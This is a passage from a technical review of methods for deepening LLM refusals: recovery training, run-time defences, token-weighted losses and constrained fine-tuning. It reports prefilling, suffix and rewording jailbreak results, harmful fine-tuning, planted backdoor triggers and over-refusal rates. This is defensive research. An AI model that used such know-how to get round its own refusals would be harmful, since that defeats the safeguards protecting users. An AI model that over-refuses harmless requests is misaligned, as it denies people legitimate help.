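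The method did not make the models nearly as resistant to prefilling as recovery examples made Llama 2, although the comparison is between different models and judges. Even with the full method, prefilling succeeded 15.3% to 29.1% of the time. But the models almost never refused harmless requests, and their scores on two tests of general ability changed by at most about three points.

### Restoring refusal at run time

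Chat models use a few special tokens to mark the start of each of their turns. Zhang and colleagues propose a defence that inserts these tokens again at intervals while the model is writing. The middle of a response then resembles the beginning of a new one, where ordinary refusal training has its strongest effect.

Both versions leave the model unchanged. In one, the model writes up to 20 tokens after the marker. If they contain a refusal, the system returns it and stops. Otherwise, it discards those tokens and continues the original answer. In the other, a small linear classifier checks the model's internal activations at the marker, and the system stops the answer if they indicate harm.

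After 500 tokens of harmful text, Gemma 2 9B refused 79% to 94% of the time with the first version and at least 99.7% with the classifier, compared with 47% to 61% with recovery training. The first version also worked on Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, which then refused more than 95% of the time even after 500 tokens of harmful text. Without it, the model refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens.

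Against the suffix attack on Gemma 2, recovery training reduced the success rate from 56% to 18%, and the classifier reduced it to 2%. The difference was larger for three attacks that reword the request. Recovery training reduced their average success rate only from 83% to 77%, while the classifier reduced it to 2%.

The classifier's near-perfect results on prefilled text call for some caution. A GPT model that Zhang and colleagues had fine-tuned to misbehave wrote the harmful text for both the prefilling tests and the classifier's training, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise that model's style. But style can't explain the results on the suffix and rewriting attacks, in which Gemma 2 wrote the answers itself.

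If the classifier does detect harm, the model already represents the harmfulness of what it is writing and continues anyway. This might explain why 256 recovery examples have such a large effect. They would only have to teach the model to act on that representation, not what harmful text looks like.

Run-time defences have practical limits that training does not. Some harmful tokens may reach the user before the system stops the answer, and anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can switch the checks off. Research on these defences continues with *J-Anchor* (November 2026), which restores refusal during generation without training and reports much lower attack success under both short and deep prefilling.

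### Over-refusal and incoherent training text

RTO's main drawback is over-refusal. Yuan and colleagues measured it with XSTest, a set of harmless requests that contain alarming words. Llama 3 70B wrongly refused 18.8% of them after ordinary safety training and 64.0% after the full method with RTO. Every "sorry" in the training data followed a harmful request, and the data contained no harmless requests that look harmful.

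Adding 200 XSTest requests to the training data cut over-refusal to 18.0%, while average attack success rose from 8.8% to 13.2%, still far below the 70.6% for ordinary training. The test probably overstates the reduction in over-refusal, because it used the remaining requests from the same collection.

The evidence on whether recovery examples increase over-refusal is less clear. Zhang and colleagues write that training on them substantially increases over-refusal, often to double-digit rates. But their table for Gemma 2 gives 12.8% on XSTest, slightly less than the original model's 14.0%. They also say that they measure over-refusal for recovery training as the increase over the original model. If the 12.8% is such an increase, the true rate would be about 27%. Their own classifier wrongly stopped only 0.4% of the answers, but this figure excludes the model's own refusals, which a user would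 also see. Lyu and colleagues report neither over-refusal nor general ability for worst-state training.

The training text is also odd. Qi and colleagues admit that their recovery examples are "not even coherent in natural language", since a harmful sentence breaks off and a refusal follows with no transition. RTO goes further by training the model to apologize after every token, even in the middle of a word. This oddness is partly deliberate, since ordinary training text lacks such cases, but it also trains the model against its general tendency to continue a text smoothly.

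Zhang and colleagues think this conflict makes the training fragile, because ordinary instruction-following rewards smooth continuation. When they fine-tuned the recovery-trained Gemma 2 on harmless instructions, its refusal rate after 100 tokens of harmful text fell from 90% to 10% in only 50 steps. The conflict may not fully explain this drop, since harmless fine-tuning can also weaken ordinary refusals.

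## Giving refusal tokens extra weight during safety training

In a refusal such as "Sorry, I can't help with that", one or two tokens determine that the model is refusing, and the rest are easy to predict from them. A plain sum of the token losses gives every token equal weight. Several teams have given more weight to the decisive tokens, which they identify by comparing models' predictions rather than by position. In the best-controlled test, which kept the total weight fixed, this lowered the attack success rate in every comparison, by 0.4 to 2.9 percentage points. That was usually about a tenth of the reduction from the whole training method. The extra weight may also make models refuse a few more harmless requests, but there is little evidence for this.

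### Two weaknesses in DPO's gradient

*Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025) begins with a criticism of direct preference optimization (DPO). In safety training, the preferred response is a refusal r to a harmful request x, and the rejected one is a harmful answer h. The margin m measures how much more the refusal has gained than the harmful answer, relative to the reference model:

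m = β · [ log(p(r | x) / p_ref(r | x)) − log(p(h | x) / p_ref(h | x)) ]

Here β is a constant that the developer sets. The loss is −log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)), and its gradient is

−β · σ(−m) · ( gradient of log p(r | x) − gradient of log p(h | x) )

The factor σ(−m) starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the margin m grows. Because it multiplies both parts of the gradient, progress on either response slows learning on both.

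One weakness is that the model learns the refusal too slowly. Harmful answers are often long, so training can easily build up a margin just by making them less likely. Suppose β is 0.1 and the harmful answer has 250 tokens. If training makes each token about 18% less likely, the answer's log-probability falls by 50 and the margin reaches 5. The factor is then 0.0067, about 75 times smaller than at the start, even if the refusal is no more likely than before.

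The other weakness is poor generalization to inputs unlike the training data. The DPO loss depends only on the probabilities of two complete responses to the bare request. Moving a given amount of probability away from the harmful answer lowers the loss equally whether it goes to a reworded version of that answer or to a polite change of subject. The loss also does not cover what the model should do when an attacker has already written part of the answer.

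### Separate objectives and a weight for each token

The paper's remedy, dual-objective optimization for refusal (DOOR), gives each response its own loss:

L_DOOR = −log p(r | x, first k tokens of h) + L_NPO

The first term trains the model to refuse after a partly harmful answer, as recovery examples do. Its gradient stays large until the refusal is likely, whatever happens to the harmful answer. The second term, negative preference optimization (NPO), makes the model unlearn the harmful answer:

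L_NPO = (2/β) · log( 1 + (p(h | x) / p_ref(h | x))^β )

NPO's gradient also fades as the harmful answer becomes unlikely. This is useful because lowering the probability of a response the model would never write can damage its other abilities. In DOOR, the fading no longer slows how the model learns to refuse.

The weighted version, W-DOOR, multiplies the loss on each refusal token by a weight. The weight comes from a proxy reward model, which is simply a copy of the model trained with DPO. If p* is the probability that this copy gives to token r_t, the token's reward is log(p*/p_ref), and its weight is

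w_t = exp( reward_t / τ ) = (p* / p_ref)^(1/τ)

The temperature τ controls how unequal the weights are. A token gets more weight if DPO made it more likely, and a weight of 1 if DPO did not change its probability. The table shows the weights for a short refusal that follows a harmful opening, calculated from invented probabilities.

| Token | Reference model | DPO-trained copy | Weight, τ = 1 | Weight, τ = 2 |
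|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry | 1% | 60% | 60 | 7.7 |
| , | 90% | 95% | 1.06 | 1.03 |
| I | 85% | 90% | 1.06 | 1.03 |
| can't | 30% | 60% | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| help | 60% | 66% | 1.1 | 1.05 |
| with | 90% | 90% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| that | 80% | 76% | 0.95 | 0.97 |

With equal weights, "Sorry" would have one seventh of the total weight. It has 89% at τ = 1 and 54% at τ = 2. The word gets this extra weight wherever the refusal starts, so unlike a 1/t weight, it doesn't shrink when the model starts refusing late in an answer.

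It also differs from mellowmax, which gives a heavy weight to any token that the model finds unlikely. An odd word that both the reference model and the DPO-trained copy find unlikely gets a W-DOOR weight of about 1. (*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* makes a similar comparison between models to choose which words to protect during later fine-tuning.)

Although the paper criticizes DPO, a DPO-trained copy of the model can still supply useful weights. The copy doesn't have to refuse reliably, because it only has to raise the probability of "Sorry" by more than that of "with". But DPO may well have barely changed the model deep inside a harmful answer. The weights there would then all be close to 1, and W-DOOR would do no more than DOOR where refusal is weakest.

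### What the weights add to DOOR

The paper reports that DOOR makes models much more resistant to prefilling, suffix attacks and multi-turn attacks, which spread a harmful request over several messages. W-DOOR improves on this, and both methods keep the models' general usefulness. The suffixes came from searches on the original model, so the suffix results show resistance to attacks that weren't designed for the trained model. Searching for new suffixes against the trained model would be a harder test.

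Only a comparison of W-DOOR with DOOR can isolate the effect of the weights, because W-DOOR also differs from DPO in adding harmful beginnings and separating the two losses. W-DOOR does slightly worse than DOOR on over-refusal, with an XSTest figure of 0.440 against 0.407. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* gives the same two figures for both of the models tested, which may be a copying error. If the figures are the shares of harmless requests refused, they are also hard to reconcile with the paper's lay summary on the conference's website, which states that the method doesn't refuse safe requests too often.

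Even the comparison with DOOR mixes two changes, because W-DOOR gives some tokens more weight than others and also lets the total weight change. In the invented refusal, the weights add up to 67 at τ = 1, compared with 7 for equal weights, so the whole refusal counts almost ten times as much relative to the unlearning term. A developer could get that effect by multiplying every refusal token's loss by about ten. Some of W-DOOR's advantage over DOOR, and some of its extra over-refusal, may therefore come from the larger total weight on the refusal.

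### Weights with a fixed total

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, avoid this problem by rescaling the weights. They aim to carry a model's refusals from English to languages it has been trained on less. Llama 3 8B, for example, failed on 2.5% of the harmful requests in one English test set and on 69.5% of the same requests in Swahili.

In self-distillation, a model learns from the predictions it makes when given a more helpful prompt. For example, the student sees a request only in Bengali, while the teacher, a frozen copy of the same model, also sees it in English and is instructed to reason in English before answering in Bengali. Training lowers the KL divergence between the student's and the teacher's next-token probabilities, averaged over the positions in the response. Either the student or the teacher can write the response. When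 the student writes it and starts to comply with a harmful request, the teacher's predictions show how a safer version of the model would continue, so training can include harmful beginnings without anyone having to collect them.

The weight on each position is the product of two numbers between 0 and 1:

1. The teacher's confidence is 1 minus the entropy of its 32 most likely tokens, divided by the largest value that entropy could have. It is 1 when the teacher is certain and 0 when all 32 are equally likely.
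2. The student's error is 1 minus the probability that the student gives to the teacher's top choice.

The method then scales all the weights in a response by the same factor so that they add up to the number of tokens. Here is an invented response of four tokens.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's confidence | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Student's error | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
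| Product | 0.72 | 0.045 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Rescaled weight | 2.65 | 0.17 | 0.88 | 0.29 |
| KL divergence | 1.5 | 0.02 | 0.3 | 0.05 |

The student's error is the same size at tokens 1 and 3, but token 1 gets three times the weight because the teacher's prediction is confident there, whereas many words would fit at token 3.

Without rescaling, the loss would become too small. Qin and colleagues write that rescaling keeps training stable and prevents exploding gradients, but that can't be its main benefit, because the products never exceed 1 and so could only make the loss smaller. At the first step of training, the average product was between 0.11 and 0.19, so the total weight without rescaling would have been a ninth to a fifth of what it is with equal weights. It would have shrunk further as the student improved. A comparison with the unweighted method would then have been partly a comparison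 of learning rates.

Rescaling doesn't remove this problem completely. The weights are larger at positions where student and teacher disagree, so the average loss still rises, from 0.47 to 1.06 in the example. Qin and colleagues tried several learning rates for each training method, which should reduce the effect if that included the unweighted version. They didn't test the weights without the rescaling.

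The table shows average attack success over ten languages on MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful requests.

| Model | Before | Student writes, equal weights | Student writes, weighted | Teacher writes, equal weights | Teacher writes, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 20.3% | 6.4% | 5.9% | 13.3% | 10.4% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 21.7% | 11.1% | 10.0% | 11.3% | 9.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 22.0% | 5.0% | 2.5% | 10.0% | 8.9% |
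| Llama 3 8B | 21.2% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 4.6% | 2.9% |

The weighted version also did better in all eight comparisons on a second set of requests. Sixteen results that agree are unlikely to be due to chance, although they come from only eight pairs of trained models. The size of the gain is less certain. For Qwen 3, using 16 tokens instead of 32 in the entropy calculation reduced the 1.1-point gain on MultiJail by about 0.6 points.

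The figures for the Qwen models also partly measure fluency, because they count meaningless answers as successful attacks. After the weighted training in which the student writes the responses, Qwen 3 failed on 68% of the Swahili requests, giving unsafe answers to 7% and meaningless answers to 61%. A one-point gain in the ten-language average could come entirely from the model writing better Swahili.

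Unequal weights don't always help. In a test on Qwen 3, Qin and colleagues replaced their own weights with each of two earlier schemes for adjusting the loss at each token, and kept the rest of their method the same. On MultiJail, where lower is better, one scheme scored 10.9%, slightly better than equal weights, and the other scored 12.2%, which was worse than equal weights.

### Weighting the reasoning and the answer

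A reasoning model can make mistakes in its reasoning, its final answer or both. In *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026) trained models to reason about safety before answering, then examined the remaining failures. In about 15% of them, sound reasoning led to an unsafe answer or faulty reasoning led to a safe one. Ordinary DPO treats the reasoning and answer as one response, so it can penalize sound reasoning because of the unsafe answer that follows.

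The method weights the reasoning and the answer as whole segments, rather than weighting individual tokens. The model writes several responses to each request, and a second model scores the harmfulness of the reasoning, the answer and the whole response. Two responses form a training pair if their overall scores differ enough. The method computes one DPO loss on the reasoning tokens and another on the answer tokens, and weights each by its share of the difference in harm, so the weights always add up to one. If the rejected response is worse by 1 point in its reasoning and by 3 points in its answer, the weights are 0.25 and 0.75.

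The table compares this with ordinary DPO. Attack success is an average over 20 ways of disguising harmful requests, and MMLU is a test of general knowledge.

| Model | Attack success, DPO | Attack success, weighted | MMLU, DPO | MMLU, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 9.1% | 3.4% | 41.5% | 45.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.0% | 0.6% | 50.6% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0% | 0.8% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
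| Mistral 7B | 3.8% | 0.9% | 41.5% | 54.7% |

Mistral's MMLU score under DPO and the spread between subjects are both identical to Llama 2's, so the score is probably a copying error and the 13-point gain may not be real.

The large safety gains on Llama 2 and Mistral come almost entirely from requests translated into other languages. On these requests, attack success for Llama 2 was 26.4% with DPO and 4.1% with the weighted method. For Mistral, it was 13.4% with DPO and 1.7% with the weighted method. Llama 2's rate was 7.8% before DPO, so the weighted method mostly avoided an increase that DPO caused. On the other kinds of attack, the differences were small and neither method was consistently better.

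The result may come from splitting the loss rather than from the weights. Splitting gives the reasoning and the answer separate margins, so the model can keep learning from one after it has learned the other. This fixes a version of the fault that the DOOR paper identified in DPO's gradient, and would do so even with weights of one half each. *Beyond Safe Answers* (2026) also separates reasoning from answers in preference training, but ranks several responses instead of comparing pairs.

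### The phrase and the judgement

Extra weight on "Sorry" might teach a model to apologize more readily without making it better at recognizing harm. It would then refuse both harmful and harmless requests more often.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, provide the most direct evidence, although they changed the training text rather than the token weights. They split each of 256 refusals into a set phrase, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and an explanation of what is wrong with the request. They then fine-tuned base models on the phrase, the explanation or both, together with 1,024 ordinary instructions. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

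| Trained on | Harmless XSTest requests answered | Harmful AdvBench requests answered | Average success of jailbreak tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase, then explanation | 39% | 2% | 21% |
| Phrase only | 48% | 3% | 25% |
| Explanation only | 71% | 2% | 20% |

Without the phrase, the model answered far more harmless requests and was about as safe, though it answered 6% of a second set of harmful requests instead of 2%. Mistral 7B showed the same pattern. Moving the phrase from the beginning of the response to the end raised the share of harmless requests that Llama answered from 39% to 60%. With explanations that named the requested act, the share was 80%. Kim and Kim conclude that a set phrase leads the model to rely on superficial cues, because the phrase gives every alarming request the same response.

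This supports part of the objection. But training on the phrase alone is almost the same as training on the full refusal with all the weight on the phrase, because a model's predictions of the opening words don't depend on what follows. Going from equal weights to that extreme slightly reduced over-refusal on XSTest and made jailbreaks somewhat more successful (for Mistral, the success rate rose from 16% to 27%). So the harm seems to come from having the phrase at the start at all, and extra weight on it may add little. The small rise in W-DOOR's over-refusal figure is compatible with this.

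Hu, Datla and colleagues argue that ordinary refusals rest on shallow patterns. They switched off the parts of a model that best predicted whether an answer to a reasoning problem was correct. Simple classifiers could then no longer tell correct answers from incorrect ones, but still separated safe answers from unsafe ones almost perfectly. This shows that recognizing harm doesn't depend on those parts, but not that the model fails to recognize harm. A person can also see that a request is dangerous without working through an argument. The models that Hu, Datla and colleagues trained stayed safe when made to skip the written reasoning, so those models' refusals don't seem to depend on it either.

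*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) tests the effects of harm and alarming wording separately. The model it tested refused every harmful request, with or without alarming words, but it also refused 59% of harmless requests with alarming words and 8% of those without. The model therefore responds to wording as well as harm. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) attributes the response to wording to the training requests, which contain much harmless wording alongside the harmful part. The model learns to associate all of it with refusing. Giving the refusal tokens extra weight doesn't identify which words in the request justified the refusal.

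Models trained with DOOR and W-DOOR resist attacks unlike those in their training data, and Qin and colleagues trained on four languages but found large gains in six others. A model that had merely memorized when to apologize would probably not do this. These results are still limited evidence of judgement, because a model that had become more suspicious of every request would produce them too. To rule that out, researchers have to show that refusals of harmless requests did not also rise. Qin and colleagues mention such tests without giving results, and W-DOOR's figures suggest a slight rise.

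The objection should apply less to Qin and colleagues' weights than to W-DOOR's, because theirs emphasize more than the apology, while nearly all of W-DOOR's extra weight can fall on one word. GPT-4o, which was not given the weights, marked the safety-related parts of 1,000 responses, including statements about why a request was harmful or illegal. The average weight in those parts was about 1.6 times the average in the rest.

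Harmless training examples probably affect over-refusal more than either kind of weight does. They cut the over-refusal caused by RTO by 46 percentage points, while W-DOOR's weights changed the XSTest figure by about 3 points.

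## Protecting refusal during later fine-tuning

Further fine-tuning can undo a model's refusals within a few steps, and even harmless data can weaken them. The model's predictions change most for the first tokens of the response, so Qi and colleagues designed a loss that slows learning on those tokens. With harmful training data, this loss kept attack success low. On a harmless summarization task, taking smaller steps at the start of training protected refusals nearly as well without the new loss. A later method, PACT, protects about 50 words typical of refusals wherever they occur. It works better, though mainly because it uses the original model differently. Neither method helps if the person running the fine-tuning chooses the ordinary loss.

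### How further training erodes refusal

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

The loss and gradient were largest on the first few tokens, where the model's predictions also diverged fastest from the original model's. A model that refuses gives a compliant opening a tiny probability, so the loss on that opening is high and the gradient on its logits is close to the maximum size of 1. The rest of a harmful answer is easier to predict because ordinary refusal training mainly changes predictions for the first tokens. Under the plain sum, the early fine-tuning steps therefore change the opening more than any later position. The maximum and mellowmax would concentrate on the opening even more and probably erode refusal faster.

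Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive a formula that helps explain why the opening of a response matters so much. A small change in the model's prediction at some point in a response affects its overall rate of safe answers in proportion to the probability that the model reaches that point. For harmful answers in a model that refuses, early tokens therefore count most. Suppose the model starts to comply 1% of the time and then finishes the harmful answer 90% of the time. If it always finished, the overall rate of harm would rise from 0.9% to 1%, but if it started to comply 50% of the time, the rate would rise to 45%. Huang, Chen and Dong suggest that early tokens count most because longer beginnings are less probable. This doesn't hold in general, since there are also more long beginnings, and the probabilities of all beginnings of a given length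 add up to one.

Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusal. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the same model to summarize dialogues, attack success reached 22.1% after ten steps and 25.5% after more than 600. When they fine-tuned it to write database queries, the rates were 13.6% and 14.9%. Nearly nine tenths of the increase came in the first ten steps.

Their explanation again involves the first tokens. Chat models learn to open ordinary answers with a friendly phrase, while the answers in these datasets start directly with the content. The model gives such openings low probability, so the first gradients are large, and the change may also affect how refusals open. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) offers some support, finding that training on a model's own answers to harmless questions did much less damage than training on human-written answers.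 But a model gives high probability to the rest of its own answers as well as their openings, so this result doesn't show that the openings make the difference.

### A loss that slows learning at chosen positions

Qi and colleagues' loss compares two probabilities for each training token. One is p_t, from the model in training, and the other is a_t, from the original aligned model. They derive the loss from a reinforcement learning problem:

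1. Treat each next token v as an action with a value V(v). At position t, look for the model with the highest expected value, minus β_t times the KL divergence from the aligned model. The constant β_t sets how strongly the model must stay close to the original.
2. The best model p* gives each token the probability a(v) · exp(V(v)/β_t) / Z, where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives V(v) = β_t · log(p*(v)/a(v)) + β_t · log Z.
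3. Assume the training token is better than what the aligned model would have written, with probability σ(its value − the average value of the aligned model's own tokens). The function σ is the one in DPO's loss.
4. Substitute the expression from step 2. Z cancels, and what remains inside σ is β_t · log(p*/a) for the training token plus a KL divergence that is never negative. Dropping the divergence gives a lower bound on the probability.
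5. Put the model in training in place of p*, take minus the logarithm and multiply by 2/β_t.

The result, added up over positions, is

L = −(2/β₁) · log σ(β₁ · log(p₁/a₁)) − (2/β₂) · log σ(β₂ · log(p₂/a₂)) − …

When β_t is close to 0, the term at position t is nearly −log p_t plus a constant, so the model learns as usual. When β_t is very large, the term is nearly zero if p_t is at least a_t, and about 2 · log(a_t/p_t) otherwise. Training then discourages p_t from falling below the original probability a_t but does almost nothing to raise it above a_t.

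For values in between, the gradient is the ordinary one multiplied by

w_t = 2 · σ(−β_t · log(p_t/a_t)) = 2 / (1 + (p_t/a_t)^β_t)

This weight is 1 at the start of training, when the two models are identical, and shrinks as training makes the token more likely. The table shows the weight for a token that the aligned model gave a probability of 0.1%, such as the first word of a compliant answer.

| Probability during training | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 | β = 2 |
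|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1% | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| 10% | 0.77 | 0.18 | 0.0002 |
| 90% | 0.67 | 0.06 | 0.000002 |

A token that started with a 50% probability can at most double it, so even with β = 2 its weight stays at or above 0.4. The loss therefore mostly slows the learning of tokens that the aligned model would hardly ever have written. But it never reverses the gradient, so it doesn't push the model back once it has drifted.

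### Results on harmful and harmless data

Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. They tested the loss on three kinds of hostile data and three ordinary tasks. One hostile dataset trains the model to describe itself as totally obedient. Another trains it to answer harmful requests when a trigger is present. The table gives attack success rates after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, no rate was above 1.8%.

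| Training data | Llama 2, ordinary loss | Llama 2, constrained loss | Gemma 7B, ordinary loss | Gemma 7B, constrained loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% | 81.6% | 1.9% |
| Obedient persona | 79.5% | 8.1% | 83.6% | 9.1% |
| Planted trigger, used in the test | 90.9% | 10.9% | 82.3% | 1.9% |
| Summarization | 23.4% | 3.2% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
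| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.0% | 2.9% | 1.7% |

The models still learned the ordinary tasks with the constrained loss. Llama 2 scored 50.1 on summarization, compared with 51.7 with the ordinary loss. The constraint lowered scores most in mathematics, where Llama 2 scored 25.5 before fine-tuning, 41.7 after ordinary fine-tuning and 37.4 with the constraint. The constraint therefore removed about a quarter of the gain on a task that had barely harmed the model's refusals. Gemma's mathematics score did not fall.

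### Position, strength and warm-up

A constraint of the same strength at every position might work just as well. Qi and colleagues tested this possibility on Llama 2. The first four rows of the table are attack success rates, where lower is better, and the last two are task scores.

| | β = 0.1 everywhere | β = 0.5 everywhere | β = 2 everywhere | Strong on first five tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
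| Harmful examples | 86.2% | 7.2% | 0.5% | 4.6% |
| Obedient persona | 41.6% | 17.1% | 3.4% | 8.1% |
| Planted trigger | 74.4% | 24.3% | 1.4% | 10.9% |
| Summarization | 3.9% | 3.5% | 2.4% | 3.2% |
| Summarization score | 51.7 | 49.8 | 42.5 | 50.1 |
| Mathematics score | 39.4 | 34.8 | 2.1 | 37.4 |

The first and last columns differ only in the constraint on the first five tokens, which cut attack success after harmful training from 86.2% to 4.6%. A strong constraint on every token was safer still, but it ruined the model's performance in mathematics. So the opening needs strong protection, and leaving the later tokens nearly free lets the model learn. None of the settings protects only later tokens, so we don't know whether protecting five tokens elsewhere would have helped as much. The moderate constraint on every token came fairly close to the position-weighted one on harmful examples,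 but did worse on the trigger and in mathematics.

The summarization result needs another explanation. With β = 0.1 everywhere, the loss is close to the ordinary one, yet attack success was 3.9% instead of 23.4%. The constrained runs also used warm-up, which means that training starts with very small steps and reaches full step size after ten. Qi and colleagues tested warm-up separately:

| Attack success, Llama 2 | Ordinary loss | Ordinary loss, warm-up | Constrained loss | Constrained loss, warm-up |
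|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 88.9% | 89.4% | 29.1% | 4.6% |
| Obedient persona | 79.5% | 44.8% | 69.6% | 8.1% |
| Planted trigger | 90.9% | 80.5% | 9.7% | 10.9% |
| Summarization | 23.4% | 3.8% | 23.1% | 3.2% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2% |

On summarization, warm-up alone brought attack success down to 3.8%, while the constraint alone barely changed it. Warm-up also didn't hurt summarization performance, with a score of 51.9. Qi and colleagues' conclusion that the safety gain comes mostly from their loss is right for harmful examples and the trigger but wrong for summarization.

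The constraint and a short warm-up work together because the constraint has no effect at first. All the weights start at 1, so a few large steps can break refusal before the weights have shrunk, and the loss can't repair the damage afterwards. *DataRx* (2026) also finds that step size affects how much safety a model loses when trained on ordinary tasks. Smaller steps throughout training usually meant lower task accuracy, so a short warm-up is more attractive.

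In *LookAhead Tuning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) reran the constrained loss on Llama 2 and found little benefit. The model answered safely 99.4% of the time before fine-tuning on summarization. Afterwards, it did so 69.1% of the time with the ordinary loss and 69.7% with the constrained one. Its mathematics accuracy fell from 42.9% to 35.6%. The safety result resembles Qi and colleagues' run without warm-up, so a different training schedule may explain it.

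Liu and colleagues protect the opening of the answer by changing the data instead of the loss. Their better version starts every training answer with a neutral phrase and states that phrase in the instruction. The model can then copy the opening, so the loss and gradient there stay small even under the plain sum. After the summarization training, the model answered safely 96.7% of the time and scored 51.7 on the task, compared with 52.7 for ordinary fine-tuning. A nonsense string worked almost as well as a real phrase, which supports the idea that unexpected opening tokens cause the damage. The method protected less well against jailbreaks, with the model answering 56.7% of jailbreak prompts safely, compared with 30.6% after ordinary fine-tuning and 90.3% for the original model.

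### Refusals that turn harmful

Protecting the opening of a response isn't always enough. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, fine-tuned a Qwen coding model on harmful data and tested it on 110 harmful requests. For 32 of them, the model still gave more than 90% probability to opening with a refusal. In 22 of those cases, it began to refuse and then wrote harmful content.

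Their defence, SAFEHOLD, adds two terms to the ordinary loss on the customer's data. Both use eight harmful requests chosen by the company running the training. One term is the KL divergence between the current and original models at the first position of the response, and the other is the average token loss on a standard refusal. After training on 300 harmful examples, average attack success over five models and three sets of requests was as follows:

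| Added to the loss | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 95.1% |
| First-position term | 71.9% |
| First-position term and first refusal token | 61.7% |
| Whole refusal | 43.3% |
| First-position term and whole refusal | 23.1% |

Training on the later words of the refusal therefore helped a lot, even though undamaged models easily produce those words after the first. One explanation is that harmful fine-tuning also disrupts the model's ability to continue a refusal. The finding is compatible with Qi and colleagues' results, because their constraint covers five positions and acts on the customer's own examples, while the first-position term covers one position on eight fixed requests.

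SAFEHOLD also depends on careful tuning. Halving or doubling the weight of the refusal term raised average attack success on all five models. On one model, average attack success rose from 35% to 70% with half the weight and to 59% with double the weight.

### PACT and the 50 words

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, choose what to protect by word instead of by position. Their method, PACT, finds the words by comparing an aligned model with its base model, as W-DOOR does when it weights refusal tokens. The aligned model first writes responses to harmful requests. Both models then predict every position of those responses, and each token v in the vocabulary gets a score:

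d(v) = average of ( aligned model's probability of v − base model's probability of v )

PACT averages over all positions and responses and keeps the 50 tokens with the highest scores. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the top ten are "I", "'m", a comma, "or", "Such", "provide", "can", "cannot", "but" and "assistant". These are typical parts of a polite refusal, and few of them relate to harm. The rule doesn't compare refusals with harmless answers, so it can also select tokens that are common in chat model responses generally.

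Wang and colleagues changed the words' scores while Qwen 2.5 7B was generating text. Adding 5 to the scores of all 50 words at every step cut attack success from 33.5% to 0.5%, while the same boost for 50 random words resulted in 35.0%. Banning the 50 words raised attack success from 33.5% to only 41.5%. Wang and colleagues take these results as a sign that safety depends strongly on these words. Boosting them was enough to produce refusals, but the model still responded safely 58.5% of the time when they were banned. The test used only harmful requests, and a boost this large would probably make the model refuse many harmless ones too.

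During fine-tuning, PACT adds a weighted KL term to the ordinary loss. At each position of a training answer, it takes the aligned model's probabilities for the 50 words, multiplies each by the word's score and rescales the results to add up to one:

q_t(v) = a_t(v) · d(v) / (sum of a_t(u) · d(u) over the 50 words u)

The term is the KL divergence from q_t to the fine-tuned model's distribution over the same words, averaged over positions. The total loss is the ordinary loss plus 3 times this term.

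Multiplying by d(v) trains the model to favour the most typical refusal words more than the original aligned model did. For example, if the original model gives "can" and "cannot" equal probabilities, and "cannot" has three times the score, the target proportions are 25% and 75%. This stronger preference may be why some models refused more reliably after PACT than before any fine-tuning.

When a training answer is harmful, the aligned model predicts each word after a harmful beginning, where its preference for refusal words is weak. PACT therefore also has the aligned model predict the next word from the answer so far without the request, and mixes the two predictions. The share of the second prediction depends on how widely each model spreads its probability over the 50 words. By the formula, this share is always between 27% and 73% early in the answer, and it shrinks at later positions.

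Wang and colleagues fine-tuned four models on school mathematics with 10% harmful examples mixed in. The table shows mathematics accuracy and attack success on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. "Constrained" is their rerun of Qi and colleagues' loss.

| Model | Attack success: before | Ordinary | Constrained | PACT | Accuracy: ordinary | Constrained | PACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.0% | 94.5% | 80.0% | 29.5% | 81.7% | 56.0% | 80.9% |
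| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.5% | 87.0% | 78.5% | 0.0% | 75.6% | 77.6% | 75.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.0% | 77.0% | 34.5% | 4.0% | 46.4% | 43.7% | 44.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 86.0% | 42.5% | 14.5% | 75.7% | 78.6% | 79.8% |

PACT was much safer than the constrained loss on every model, with little loss of accuracy. The constrained loss did far worse here than in Qi and colleagues' own tests. Qwen fine-tuned with it scored 56.6% in mathematics, the same as before fine-tuning. Different models, requests and judges may explain part of the discrepancy, and researchers seldom tune a rival method as carefully as their own. Wang and colleagues measured task accuracy and attack success but not over-refusal, which is a likely side effect of pulling a model towards refusal words.

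### Weighting by place or by word

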